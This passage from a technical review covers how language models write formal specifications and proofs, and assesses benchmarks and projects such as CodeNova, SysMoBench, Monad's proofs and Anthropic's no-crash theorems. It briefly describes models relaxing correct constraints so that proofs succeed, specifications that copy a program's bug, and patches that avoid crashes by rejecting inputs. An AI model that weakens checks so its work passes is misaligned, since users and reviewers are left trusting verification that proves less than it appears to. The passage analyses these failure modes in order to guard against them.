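| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 36 | 33 |

GPT-5.5 let the fewest faulty programs through, but when it let one through, the specification had usually copied the program's mistake. A reviewer could easily miss the mistake because such a specification can look detailed and complete.

The classification relied on up to 40 tests per program and agreed only moderately with people's judgements. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results probably understate what these models can do.

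One of the correct programs shows why following the code is tempting. The task is to count the cells in a growing diamond. It starts as one cell, and each step adds every cell that shares a side with it. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a postcondition with the same formula:

```
precondition:    n is between 0 and 32,768
postcondition:   the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1
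program:         return 2n(n − 1) + 1
```

Frama-C proved this immediately, but the proof shows only that the formula equals itself. If the program had contained the wrong formula, copying it would have produced an equally valid proof.

When GPT-5.5 also saw the problem, it wrote a specification based on the description of the diamond. The first diamond has one cell, and the nth has 4(n − 1) more than the one before. This agrees with the program, because

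```
2(n − 1)(n − 2) + 1  +  4(n − 1)  =  2n(n − 1) + 1
```

But proving it for every n takes induction, which Frama-C's solvers don't do automatically, so verification failed. The specification that captured more of the request was harder to prove. Across all three models, 22.7% of the specifications for correct programs passed verification when the model saw only the code, and 18.5% when it also saw the problem. Someone who looked only at pass rates would conclude that showing the model the problem was a hindrance.

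Feeding the verifier's errors back to the model carries the same risk. If the program is correct, a failed proof usually means that the specification or its supporting statements need work, but a faulty program may be right to fail, and a model that keeps revising the specification can end up describing the fault. Wang and colleagues let a second model stop the revisions once the specification seemed to match the problem, even if verification had failed. On faulty programs, this raised the average share of faithful specifications from 25.0% to 29.5%. GPT-5.5 did best after the first revision and then got worse.

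The researchers also compared their method with HoarePrompt, in which a language model describes in plain English what is true at each point in a program and then judges whether the program is correct. On a subset of the problems, GPT-5.5 with HoarePrompt accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the faulty ones. When GPT-5.5 instead wrote formal specifications after seeing the code, 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the faulty ones passed verification. If half of all programs were correct, 93% of those that HoarePrompt accepted would be correct, compared with 87% of those that passed verification. In this experiment, a learned check alone was better evidence that a program was correct than a formal proof against a specification the model had written.

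### One model writes the specification and the code

Writing the specification before the code avoids this problem, but the same model usually writes both. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, using their benchmark VeriCodeBench, which has 400 small tasks, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. For each task, a model reads the request, writes a specification and then writes a program that has to meet it.

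For each task, the researchers wrote a list of guarantees that a specification must cover. A solver checks whether the model's specification implies each guarantee and whether its precondition allows every input that should be valid. No language model takes part in the scoring. The solver searches only a limited number of combinations and gives no credit for anything it can't interpret, so some adequate specifications may count as incomplete.

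Averaged over four models and four languages, 71.0% of the programs passed verification, but only 44.1% passed with a specification that covered the whole request. So more than a third of the verified programs had proofs that left out something the user had requested. With Kimi K2.7 Code on the Rust tasks, only 57 of the 91 verified programs had complete specifications.

In one Python task, the function should return x if a flag is true and y if it is false. Claude Sonnet 5 first wrote only this postcondition:

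```python
Ensures(Implies(flag, Result() == x))
```

A program that always returns x would satisfy it.

Repairing programs until they verify does little to close such gaps. When DeepSeek V3.2 used the verifier's error messages to repair its C programs, the number that passed rose from 34 to 60, but the number that also had complete specifications rose only from 8 to 11.

### Why shared misreadings pass verification

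A specification can be detailed and still describe the wrong task. Suppose a user asks for `remove_duplicates` and wants every copy of a repeated number removed, but the model writes a postcondition requiring each distinct number in the input to appear exactly once in the result. It then writes the usual program, which keeps one copy of each number. The program meets the postcondition for every list, so the proof succeeds.

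If M is the set of input–output pairs that the model thinks the user wants, the verifier checks the program p against M:

```
checked:   (x, p(x)) is in M           for every valid x
wanted:    (x, p(x)) is in R_request   for every valid x
```

Since the model wrote p to fit M, the check tends to succeed even when M is far from R_request. Verification can expose a mistake in turning M into a specification or a program, but not a mistake in M itself.

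Suppose a model misreads one request in ten. If the specification and the program came from two independent readings, both would be wrong for only 1% of requests. For another 18%, only one would be wrong, and the proof would often fail, revealing the problem. If both came from a single reading, both would be wrong for 10% of requests, and all of these could pass verification. If two models read the request separately, both would be wrong for between 1% and 10% of requests, because an ambiguous phrase tends to mislead both.

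The proof may be of little use even when the model understands the request and writes a correct program. If Codex had written a correct program for the pairing problem, that program would have passed verification against the postcondition that excluded only pairs of even numbers. If somebody later introduced a bug that produced the pair (3,6), the new version would also pass.

### CodeNova

Qian and colleagues also built CodeNova, a system that tries to make the specification more complete before the model writes any code. The model first lists the conditions in the request, such as valid inputs, results and what must stay unchanged. It then translates the list into a specification, compares this with the request and fills any gaps it notices. The model can't change the specification after that. If verification fails, it may repair only the program and its proof annotations, such as loop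 invariants. VeriGuard has no such rule, so its model can get a proof to succeed by relaxing a correct constraint.

| Method | Passed verification | Passed with a complete specification |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.0% | 44.1% |
| More careful specification | 65.6% | 45.6% |
| More careful specification and repair (CodeNova) | 75.7% | 49.1% |

The more careful specifications covered more of the requests but were harder to satisfy. For a C function that adds the number at address b to the number at address a, the new specification also required the number at b to stay the same. This requirement fails if a and b are the same address. The specification didn't rule that out, so Frama-C couldn't complete the proof. With the simpler specification, the proof had passed and this case went unnoticed.

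CodeNova's review is a learned check by the same model that wrote the specification. It can catch a missing branch, as it did with the flag in the Python task, but a model that has misread the request will probably approve a specification based on that misreading. Even with CodeNova, about a third of the verified programs had incomplete specifications.

Claude Sonnet 5 did best, and 65.5% of its programs passed verification with a complete specification. When the researchers supplied their handwritten specifications, 98% of its programs passed.

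## The Claude Agent SDK: proofs about a formal model of existing code

Verus and Frama-C read the program they verify. Much existing software has no such verifier, so people write a mathematical description of it, called a formal model, and prove things about the model. In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 do this for the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues explain in *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (2026) that Claude described parts of the SDK in Lean and in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system's state can change. Tolmach and Klaus report that a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are faults that depend on the order in which simultaneous parts of a program act.

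Some readers of Cherny's post concluded that anyone could now verify software with a prompt. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real but argue that finding them doesn't show whether the rest of the SDK is correct.

### Why writing a formal model exposes bugs

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, use the example of a spinlock from the operating system Asterinas. It lets only one thread at a time use some shared data, where a thread is one of several sequences of instructions running at once. A thread checks whether the lock is free and, if so, takes it. In Asterinas, both happen in a single step that no other thread can interrupt. Suppose a programmer had used two steps instead:

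```rust
fn try_acquire_lock(&self) -> bool {
    if self.lock.load() { return false; }  // another thread has it
    self.lock.store(true);                 // take it
    true
}
```

This works whenever only one thread wants the lock. To describe it in TLA+, somebody has to decide which steps other threads can interrupt. An accurate formal model has two actions:

```
Look(t) == /\ pc[t] = "trying" /\ lock = FALSE
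           /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "saw it free"]
           /\ lock' = lock
Take(t) == /\ pc[t] = "saw it free"
           /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "has the lock"]
           /\ lock' = TRUE
```

Here `pc[t]` records how far thread t has got, `/\` means "and", and a prime marks a value after the step. The rule is that two threads never hold the lock at once. TLC, the standard checker for TLA+, tries every order of steps and finds one that breaks the rule: thread A looks at the lock, thread B looks at it, A takes it, and B takes it too. An ordinary test would hit this order only by chance.

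A developer can then try to reproduce the failure in the real program. If it happens there, the bug is real, even if the formal model is inaccurate elsewhere. Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, an add-on for coding agents that follows Cherny's method, includes this step. The agent traces each counterexample to lines of source code, checks whether the program's shipped settings allow it, and tries to reproduce it.

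Sometimes just asking the questions that have to be answered to build a formal model is enough to expose a bug. For a queue that several threads share, Tolmach and Klaus list questions the programmer may never have considered, such as whether the program can run out of memory and which operations are indivisible.

TLC can check only finite cases. In Mészáros and colleagues' example of computers electing a leader, three computers have 38 possible states between them, but nine have more than a million. Only a proof covers every number of computers. Wayne explains in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) that TLA+ also can't directly express some properties, because it checks each run separately. For example, checking that a phone never uses more power in energy-saving mode than in normal mode requires comparing two runs. Many security properties also require this kind of comparison.

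### When the formal model differs from the code

Suppose Claude had read the faulty lock and described it with a single action:

```
Acquire(t) == /\ pc[t] = "trying" /\ lock = FALSE
              /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "has the lock"]
              /\ lock' = TRUE
```

This mistake is easy to make because a lock is supposed to work this way. TLC would find no violation, and a proof for any number of threads would succeed, but two threads could still hold the real lock at once. Tolmach and Klaus's main objection to Cherny's method is that Claude's interpretation of the code could similarly omit something, such as an error path.

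A proof about the formal model applies to the program if

```
runs of the program  ⊆  runs of the formal model
```

because a rule that holds in every run of the formal model then holds in every run of the program. Extra runs in the formal model can cause false alarms, while missing runs can hide bugs. The single-action description lacks the run in which both threads look before either takes the lock.

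SysMoBench measures how often language models get this wrong. Cheng and colleagues collected eleven systems, each with 175 to 5,360 lines of code. A language model writes a formal model of each system in TLA+, and the benchmark scores the formal model on its syntax, whether TLC can run it, whether it conforms to the code, and whether it obeys rules the system should satisfy. To test conformance, the researchers add logging to the real system, run it, and check whether the formal model allows the logged behavior. The conformance score is the share of the code's actions that the logs cover and the formal model reproduces without error.

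In SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA*, most of the newer language models scored close to 100% on syntax, but the leading ones averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on the system's rules. They did well on simple locks and much worse on large distributed systems.

One of these systems was Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. The copies stay consistent through Raft, a well-known protocol with a published TLA+ specification. When the researchers asked Claude to specify Etcd's version of Raft, the result had valid syntax and ran in TLC. But it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper and contained little about Etcd. Proofs about that specification would only have shown again that Raft works.

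Claude Sonnet made a subtler mistake with ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. When ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, each keeps only the latest vote from every other server. Sonnet's formal model kept the old votes too, so if a server switched its vote from A to B, the model would count both votes instead of only the vote for B. The model also rejected messages from a later round of the election. A real server accepts such a message after advancing its own round counter, so the model lacked states that occur in every election.

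People make similar mistakes. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) found that differences between formal models and code are common, often because programmers have optimised the code. For example, a single action in ZooKeeper's protocol corresponds to several simultaneous operations in the program. Lim's *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports bugs in every Raft program that the testing company Antithesis had examined, even though the protocol has a formal specification.

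The 46% average probably understates what Opus 5.5 can do as a coding agent. SIGOPS describes current coding agents as already strong at this work, and Specula, an agent from the team behind the benchmark, gets full marks for conformance. In its own evaluation, *Specula* (2026) found 62 bugs. An agent without special tools found two, and one with TLA+ tools but no check against the code found three. Both agents also reported violations that couldn't happen in the real programs, because their formal models left out the details that prevent them.

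### Four ways to connect a formal model to the code

The lightest check that Tolmach and Klaus recommend is differential fuzzing. A developer compiles the formal model into a program, runs it and the original on the same generated inputs, and compares the results. This catches some mistakes with little effort, but it doesn't check any inputs that weren't generated. It is also poor at finding timing errors. For example, if only one thread at a time tries to acquire the lock, the faulty code and the single-action formal model always give the same result.

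Replaying recorded runs works better for such systems. SIGOPS divides each log into steps, each consisting of an action and the states before and after it. TLC then checks whether the formal model allows each step, which shows which action is wrong. A log in which both threads saw the lock free before either took it would contradict the single-action formal model. But if that never happened during the recorded run, every step would match. In one of SIGOPS's tests, the program never used one of Asterinas's ways of acquiring a lock, so the logs provided no evidence about that action.

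Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes a thorough use of this method. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote formal models of the Raft code used by Etcd and HashiCorp. The team then alternated between TLC, test runs and proof attempts, and repaired the code or the formal model after each failure. They stopped when the proofs succeeded and every test run matched the formal model. People still had to choose which features to include and review the safety properties. The proofs cover all runs of the formal models, but the evidence that the programs behave like those models comes from the test runs.

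The comparison can continue after the software is deployed. *Runtime Protocol Refinement Checking for Distributed Protocol Implementations*, by Ding, Wang and colleagues, describes a way to monitor a running system and alert its operators when its behaviour reveals a mistake in how programmers implemented the protocol. This covers situations that no test produced, but the alert comes only after the program has misbehaved.

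Mechanical translation covers the whole program instead of a sample of its runs. A tool converts the code into a formal model using fixed rules, which come from a precise definition of the programming language. It translates error paths like any other code, so it won't leave one out because it seems unimportant. Correcting a wrong rule fixes the translation of every program, whereas correcting one of Claude's formal models fixes only that model. Until someone notices the wrong rule, though, proofs can be misleading, so the translator and the language definition are part of the trusted base.

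Google's zerocopy team is building a system of this kind for unsafe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler can't guarantee memory safety. According to Lean (2026), developers write specifications in comments beside the code, and a tool called Aeneas connects the Rust program to the proof assistant. For operations the tool can't analyse, developers state the precondition and postcondition as axioms, so the proofs depend on those axioms being true.

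A proved translator removes the need to trust the translation rules. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler. Its developers proved that it translates each construct of the language correctly, then extended the proof to whole programs by induction on their structure. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took six person-years and 100,000 lines of Rocq, eight times the size of the compiler itself. The definitions of the source and target languages could still be wrong. Another way to avoid trusting a compiler is to prove properties of the compiled code, as Anthropic did for 123 open-source libraries.

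### Proofs about the Monad client

Category Labs develops software for the Monad blockchain. It first proved a property of a formal model and later proved that some of the C++ code matches that model.

Category Labs wanted to prove that every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it runs. If one can't, the blockchain stops. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before running them, so they use a balance that is three blocks old to check whether a sender can pay. The sender may have spent the money since then, so Monad reserves up to 10 MON, its currency, in each account for fees and cancels most transactions that would cut into the reserve.

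The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, without help from AI agents. Category Labs thinks agents could now do more than 95% of it and cut the time to less than a week. The work exposed a flaw before anyone had written the code. The design checked only the sender's balance, but a transaction from Bob can trigger a program that empties Alice's account. Alice then can't pay the fee for her next transaction, which Monad's computers may already have accepted.

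The proof couldn't rule out bugs in parts of the software that the formal model omitted. Monad runs transactions in parallel using provisional balances, then checks whether the assumptions behind each result still hold. The C++ code for the reserve didn't record one of its assumptions about balances, so it could use an outdated number. A computer on the test network crashed when a transaction couldn't be paid for. Category Labs fixed the bug before the public launch and later proved that the C++ function matches the formal model, which would have caught the bug if done earlier.

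For proofs about C++, Category Labs uses cpp2v, which takes the Clang compiler's representation of a program, a tree of statements and expressions, and copies it into Rocq with as few changes as possible. A translation that changed more could make the proofs easier, but it would be harder to trust. Another tool, BRiCk, supplies the precondition and postcondition of each kind of C++ statement and does most of the reasoning by fixed rules. Language models can often provide the rest, such as loop invariants.

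One of these proofs exposed a bug in a function called `page_commit`, which read two arrays through a pointer to the first. C++ doesn't allow this even when the arrays are next to each other in memory, as they were here, so the compiler may assume that it never happens. Category Labs wrote a small program with a similar mistake. It stored 123 at the start of the second of two arrays, then overwrote it with 0 by writing past the end of the first. The optimised program returned 123 although the memory contained 0.

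In June 2026, Category Labs tested whether Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, could find four of the bugs in the original designs and code:

| Bug | Ordinary review | With a formal specification |
|---|---|---|
| The design checks only the sender's balance | Missed | No result given |
| A change to the size of the reserve takes effect at the wrong time | Found | No result given |
| The code relies on an outdated balance | Missed | Found when asked for a counterexample |
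| `page_commit` reads past the end of an array | Missed, despite a hint | No result given |

The results show that AI review can miss serious bugs, but not that verification finds more bugs overall. Category Labs already knew about these four bugs, mostly from its verification work. Claude also found a different flaw in the first design and a bug in C++ code that nobody had tried to verify. There were few trials, and newer versions sometimes improve quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 had found the second bug only when it attempted a proof.

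A formal specification helped Claude find the outdated-balance bug before it had proved anything. Claude first sketched a mistaken proof that the code was correct, then found the bug when asked to look for a counterexample. Category Labs has seen agents spend days trying to prove a false statement that they could refute immediately when asked. Category Labs now writes the specification, asks for counterexamples, corrects the design, and only then attempts a proof.

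The fee proof still assumes seven properties of the program that runs transactions. Nobody has verified the Rust code that decides which transactions to accept. The fee property also doesn't cover everything users want. It allows the system to cancel transactions unnecessarily, and an internal review found that the system was doing so.

### Proof obligations generated from C programs

Tu and colleagues tried to automate the proofs. They took 131 C programs, averaging 43 lines each, from a software verification competition. Frama-C turned each program and its annotations into proof obligations, logical statements that together imply the program meets its specification. An agent called AutoRocq then tried to prove these statements in Rocq.

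At each point, the agent sees what remains to be proved. It can search Rocq's library for a useful fact or propose the next step, and Rocq reports whether the step works. In a sample of 70 obligations, the agent proved 44% with the search function and about 30% without it.

One obligation required the agent to prove that a whole number between −9 and 10 whose square is at least 100 must be 10. The agent succeeded in 157 seconds, although 48 of its 59 attempted steps failed. An expert with more than six years' experience in formal verification took 20 minutes.

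Frama-C can't work out loop invariants, so Tu and colleagues had language models propose them. They tested each proposal and asked for a new one if a test exposed a mistake. An invariant that passes these tests can still be wrong, but it can't lead to a false proof of the whole program, because the proof must also show that the invariant holds, which is impossible if the invariant is wrong.

Using GPT-4.1, AutoRocq proved 198 of the 641 obligations, or 30.9%. The best earlier tool proved about 179. The average cost was $1.22 per obligation. AutoRocq also proved 12 obligations about memory-management code from the Linux kernel, while the other tools proved between two and ten.

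A newer language model would probably prove more obligations, and some may be unprovable because of wrong invariants. But a program counts as verified only when every obligation has a proof, and these programs had about five difficult obligations each. The share of fully verified programs could therefore be much lower than 30.9%.

The properties were also simpler than Monad's. Tu and colleagues checked that calculations don't overflow and that programs never reach certain error states. They could generate the overflow annotations automatically, whereas Category Labs had to work out what the reserve was supposed to guarantee.

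## Proofs that 123 open-source libraries do not crash under test

In October 2026, Anthropic published a project on proving statements about compiled programs, the machine instructions that a processor runs. It worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, and had Claude write the proofs. Nobody had to translate the source code into a formal model, a step in which a language model may leave out part of the program. The specifications came from existing tests.

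### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A library is a collection of functions and doesn't run by itself, so a fuzzer needs a small program, called a harness, that receives the generated bytes and passes them to the library. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, uses such harnesses to fuzz open-source software continuously. For cJSON, a C library that reads and writes the data format JSON, a simplified harness might look like this:

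```c
int test_one_input(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char *text = copy_as_string(data, size);
    cJSON *tree = cJSON_Parse(text);       // read the text as JSON
    if (tree != NULL) cJSON_Delete(tree);  // release the memory
    free(text);
    return 0;
}
```

The harness specifies only how to use the library and contains no expected results. Fuzzing relies on the assumption that no input should make the library crash.

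Anthropic and Theorem turned tests of this kind into theorems in four steps:

1. They compiled the harness and the library into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set.
2. They converted the harness automatically into a formal statement about all inputs.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the statement in Rocq, and Rocq checked it.
4. If a proof attempt exposed a bug, Claude patched the library and proved the statement about the patched version.

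EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property in plain words, and it amounts to this:

```
for every input of less than 64 MB:
    the compiled test program exits normally,
    without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion
```

The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try a noticeable fraction of them. A proof covers all of them at once. For a loop that reads text, for example, Claude might prove the invariant that the reading position never passes the end of the input, whatever the input contains.

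The automatic conversion leaves little room for misinterpretation. When Claude described the Agent SDK, it decided what the theorem should be. Here the conversion produced the theorem from the harness, so Claude could fail to find a proof but couldn't choose a theorem that was easier to prove. In effect, the people who wrote the harnesses, often years earlier, had written the specifications.

### Bugs that the proofs exposed

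A small example shows why a proof can find bugs that a fuzzer misses. Suppose a library copies a name from its input like this:

```c
uint16_t length = end - start;        // can hold at most 65,535
char *copy = malloc(length + 1);      // reserve memory
memcpy(copy, start, end - start);     // copy the name
```

If the name has n characters, the program writes n bytes into a block of memory. The variable `length` has only 16 bits, so it wraps round to 0 at 65,536, and the size of the block is (n mod 65,536) + 1. Leaving aside the case where `malloc` runs out of memory, a proof that the copy is safe has to establish

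```
n  ≤  (n mod 65,536) + 1
```

This inequality holds for names of up to 65,535 characters. For a name one character longer, the inequality would require 65,536 to be at most 1. The program reserves one byte but writes 65,536, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. A fuzzer that generates mostly short inputs might run for years without producing such a name. Someone attempting the proof gets stuck on the inequality straight away, and the values that violate it describe the input that triggers the bug. Storing the length in a larger variable fixes the code.

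According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. It is now in the public list of security flaws as CVE-2026-56132.

The repairs need more scrutiny than the proofs. Rocq confirms that the patched program doesn't crash, but the theorem doesn't require the program to work as well as before. The simplest way to stop a crash is to reject the input that causes it, and a patch that also rejected harmless inputs would satisfy the theorem. Maaz and colleagues' agent proposed a similarly superficial patch for NumPy's `wald` function. The library's ordinary tests and its maintainers' review are still needed to check whether a patch preserves the code's intended behavior.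 Until the maintainers adopt the patch, the theorem also applies to a slightly different program from the one people use.

### Proofs too long to read

The theorems cover 239 entry points, about two harnesses per library. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or around 750,000 lines per entry point. For cJSON, 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof, a ratio of about 1,600 to 1. By comparison, CompCert's proof is eight times the size of the compiler.

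Much of this length comes from working on compiled code. One line of C can become many instructions, and the program also contains standard C library routines for tasks such as reserving memory. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction.

Rocq checks every step of these proofs, so a reviewer doesn't need to read them, only the theorem, the harness and the formal model of the machine. A proof's length mainly affects how much work it takes to produce and recheck. Length could also become a nuisance when a library changes, because a small edit to the source can alter many of the compiled instructions.

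Experts could not have written proofs for all 123 libraries by hand, though the seL4 team's 20 person-years of work proved much more than the absence of crashes.

### A property that fits every program

Almost no user wants a program to crash, whatever the program is for, so the same theorem suits a JSON library, an image decoder and a database. Most of the systems described so far work mainly on finding out what the user wants the code to do. Anthropic and Theorem could skip that step for all 123 libraries.

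The theorem does not rule out wrong answers, so "does not crash" is far too weak a specification for either `cJSON_Parse` or `remove_duplicates`. If somebody changed `cJSON_Parse` so that it rejected every text, the harness above would still exit normally, and the proof would become much shorter. Both versions of `remove_duplicates` would also pass.

A no-crash theorem also does not rule out most logic bugs because, as Anthropic notes, these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Memory errors are still worth eliminating, because an attacker who can make a program write outside its own memory can sometimes take control of it.

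A harness can say more if its author adds an assertion. One for cJSON could write the data back out as text, read that text again and compare the results:

```c
char *printed = cJSON_Print(tree);
cJSON *again = cJSON_Parse(printed);
assert(cJSON_Compare(tree, again, true));
```

The theorem rules out failed assertions, so a proof would now show that cJSON preserves the data for every input below the limit. A `cJSON_Parse` that rejected everything could still pass if the harness skipped the comparison for rejected texts. Each assertion makes the theorem stronger, but whoever writes it has to decide what the library should do. For cJSON, that requires knowing something about JSON, such as whether 1 and 1.0 count as the same number.

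*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people mean many different things when they call a system formally verified, and that such systems can still have bugs. Here, "Claude verified cJSON" could be misread as a claim that cJSON reads JSON correctly, which the theorem doesn't prove.

### Proof-carrying code completions

The idea of proving general safety properties, so that users needn't write specifications, dates back at least to the 1990s, when the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code. The supplier of a program sends a proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Checking takes far less work than proving, so the recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier.

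*Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) applied this to code from language models. The model runs on a company's powerful computers and has to supply a proof with each piece of code, and the user's machine checks the proof. The user chooses safety properties from a list, such as "no file path contains `..`", and can reuse them for every later request. A team could also set the properties once for everybody.

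Their system routes every dangerous operation, such as opening or writing a file, through a small set of functions. Each of these functions gets a precondition that enforces the chosen property. In simplified Dafny, the function that attaches a file name to a folder might begin like this:

```dafny
method Join(folder: string, file: string) returns (path: string)
  requires !Contains(file, "..")
```

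Any code that calls `Join` must come with a proof that the file name contains no double dots. Dafny checks each call separately, so it can check a fragment of a program before the rest exists. If verification fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to five times in the prototype.

In the case study's only task, GPT-4 had to write a function that adds an externally supplied file name to the folder path `/home/user/documents/`. Its Python version works for ordinary names but lets an attacker leave the folder, because each `..` in a path means "go up one level". For example, the name `../../../etc/passwd` leads to the system's list of users. In Dafny, GPT-4 wrote a safe version on its first attempt, which used about 3,350 tokens and cost 11 cents.

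GPT-4 gave its new function a precondition that excludes dangerous names, however, so the caller has to make sure the name is harmless. If the caller is also verified code, Dafny checks that it does this. If an unverified program passes in a name straight from a web form, somebody still has to write the check. Kamran and colleagues confirmed that the preconditions weren't contradictory, since contradictory preconditions would rule out every call and make the function trivially safe.

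The formal preconditions were also written by hand, and a general property may not ensure what it was meant to. For example, a ban on `..` in file names doesn't keep a program inside a folder. Python's function for joining paths discards the folder if the file name begins with a slash, so `/etc/passwd` would escape without any dots. The ban would also forbid a harmless file called `notes..txt`. People can read and discuss such a property, however.

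Even a perfect rule about paths does not check whether code does what the user asked. Kamran and colleagues open with a function that GitHub Copilot completed in 2023. The comment asked for the user's public key, which is safe to share, but the code returned the private key. A rule against double dots would have allowed it. The prototype also has a property that forbids access to sensitive files. That property might have blocked the function, but it could not have supplied the right key.

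### Checking zlib against its published standard

Some programs, such as the data compression library zlib, have long had written specifications. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the format.

A decompressor must not give a wrong answer. RFC 1950, the standard for the zlib format, requires the first two bytes of the data, read as one number, to be a multiple of 31. The common opening bytes 78 9C (in hexadecimal) stand for 30,876, which is 31 × 996. If a transmission error changes the second byte to 9D, the number is no longer a multiple of 31, and the decompressor must detect the error. A decompressor that ignored it could satisfy a no-crash theorem but would violate the standard. The format also ends with a checksum of the original data, which lets the decompressor detect later damage.

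The standard leaves some choices open, as a user's request does. Many different compressed files can represent the same data, and a faithful specification has to accept all of them. A program that produces larger files than necessary still conforms to the standard.

RFC 1950 is written in English, so a formal proof needs a translation of it into a formal specification, which could contain mistakes. But the RFC is a better starting point than a sentence from a user, because it is short and precise, programmers have worked with it since 1996, and many existing files can serve as tests.

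The no-crash theorems are about compiled programs, so they also cover the runtime, the supporting code that a language adds to its programs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which a fuzzer found while testing another version of zlib. That version had been proved correct in Lean, but the proof didn't cover the runtime.

### A verified interpreter for part of Python

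Anthropic and Theorem also formally verified new code written by AI. They had Claude write an interpreter in Rust that runs programs in a subset of Python, and used Verus to prove that it follows a specification of what those programs should do. The proof needed this specification because an interpreter that never crashes can still give wrong results, such as printing 5 for `2 + 2`.

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) explains that Python has a reference manual but no precise official specification. In practice, the language is whatever CPython does, the program that runs almost all Python code. The project therefore had to supply its own specification for the interpreter, which describes CPython's behaviour within the chosen subset.

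Division gives an idea of what such a specification must settle. In Python, `-7 // 2` is −4, because the result is rounded down. Rust's ordinary division rounds towards zero and gives −3. A specification could define the result for a positive divisor b like this:

```
a // b  is the whole number q for which  q·b ≤ a < (q + 1)·b
```

For −7 and 2, the value −4 fits, because −8 ≤ −7 < −6. The value −3 doesn't, because −6 is greater than −7. If Claude had used Rust's division, Verus could not have completed the proof. A random test would expose the mistake only if it divided two numbers with opposite signs, the division left a remainder, and the result affected the program's output.

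To compare the two methods, Anthropic and Theorem planted seven bugs in the interpreter. Random tests missed five of them, and the proof caught all seven.

Seven bugs are too few to say how much random tests miss in general. At 95% confidence, the true share of bugs they miss could be between 29% and 96%. The proof caught all seven, which is not very surprising because a verifier that works correctly can't accept a program that violates its specification. The result does show that the specification was detailed enough to exclude these bugs, which many specifications in the experiments with Verus and Frama-C were not. A developer would also want to know how often a harmless change breaks the proof.

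If a language model wrote both the specification and the interpreter, both could contain the same misreading of Python. OpenNET describes a separate check against this. The project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both the new interpreter and CPython, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. This tests more than the interpreter, as two lines show:

```
proved:  interpreter(p) = specification(p)   for every program p in the subset
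tested:  interpreter(p) = CPython(p)         for 1.7 million programs p
```

Whenever the second line holds, the specification must also agree with CPython on that program. A disagreement with CPython indicates an error in the specification, because the proof rules out a difference between the specification and the interpreter. There were roughly 850 disagreements, all in known edge cases.

This combination is effective because CPython provides an independent source of right answers, so neither a language model nor a user has to judge what Python should do. But the evidence that the specification matches CPython is only as strong as the random programs used to test it. Tests of that kind missed most of the planted bugs, so they could also have missed a mistake in the specification that shows up just as rarely.

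Andrews and Zhang produced a formal description of Python in a different way, by having Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's C functions into Lean line by line. One of these functions calculates how many numbers a range contains. For a range that starts at 0, stops before 10 and goes up in steps of 3, it computes 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3, which is 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. The Lean copy also reproduces the way C's arithmetic wraps round when a number gets too large, since the two versions could otherwise differ there.

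They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent, which hadn't written the copy, then had to accept the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython. The proof attempts also led to 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

Those bugs complicate the idea that CPython defines Python. An exact copy of CPython includes its mistakes, so an interpreter proved equivalent to the copy would have to reproduce them. A person has to decide which odd behaviour programs rely on and which is wrong, as dateutil's maintainers did with the date of Easter.

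### What the no-crash theorems leave out

The theorems describe a single-threaded program. Real applications often run several threads, and if one deletes a JSON tree while another is reading it, the second reads freed memory. The application can then crash even if each thread uses cJSON exactly as the harness does.

The environment is also simplified. The program runs in a formal model of a Linux process with a fixed amount of memory, and the proof assumes that the real system responds to requests as the model does. OpenNET adds that the proofs don't cover faulty hardware or dynamic linking, in which a program loads its libraries from separate files when it starts. The processor and Linux models are both part of the trusted base.

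A less obvious limit is that a theorem about "every input" covers only the code that some input can reach through the harness, which may not be the whole library. The cJSON harness above reads a text and deletes the result, but never calls the functions that change an existing tree, so the theorem would hold even if those functions had a mistake. Trail of Bits' *harness-writing*, a guide for coding agents, warns that a poorly written harness can miss entire subsystems. With fuzzing, developers can look for such gaps by measuring which lines the tests reached.

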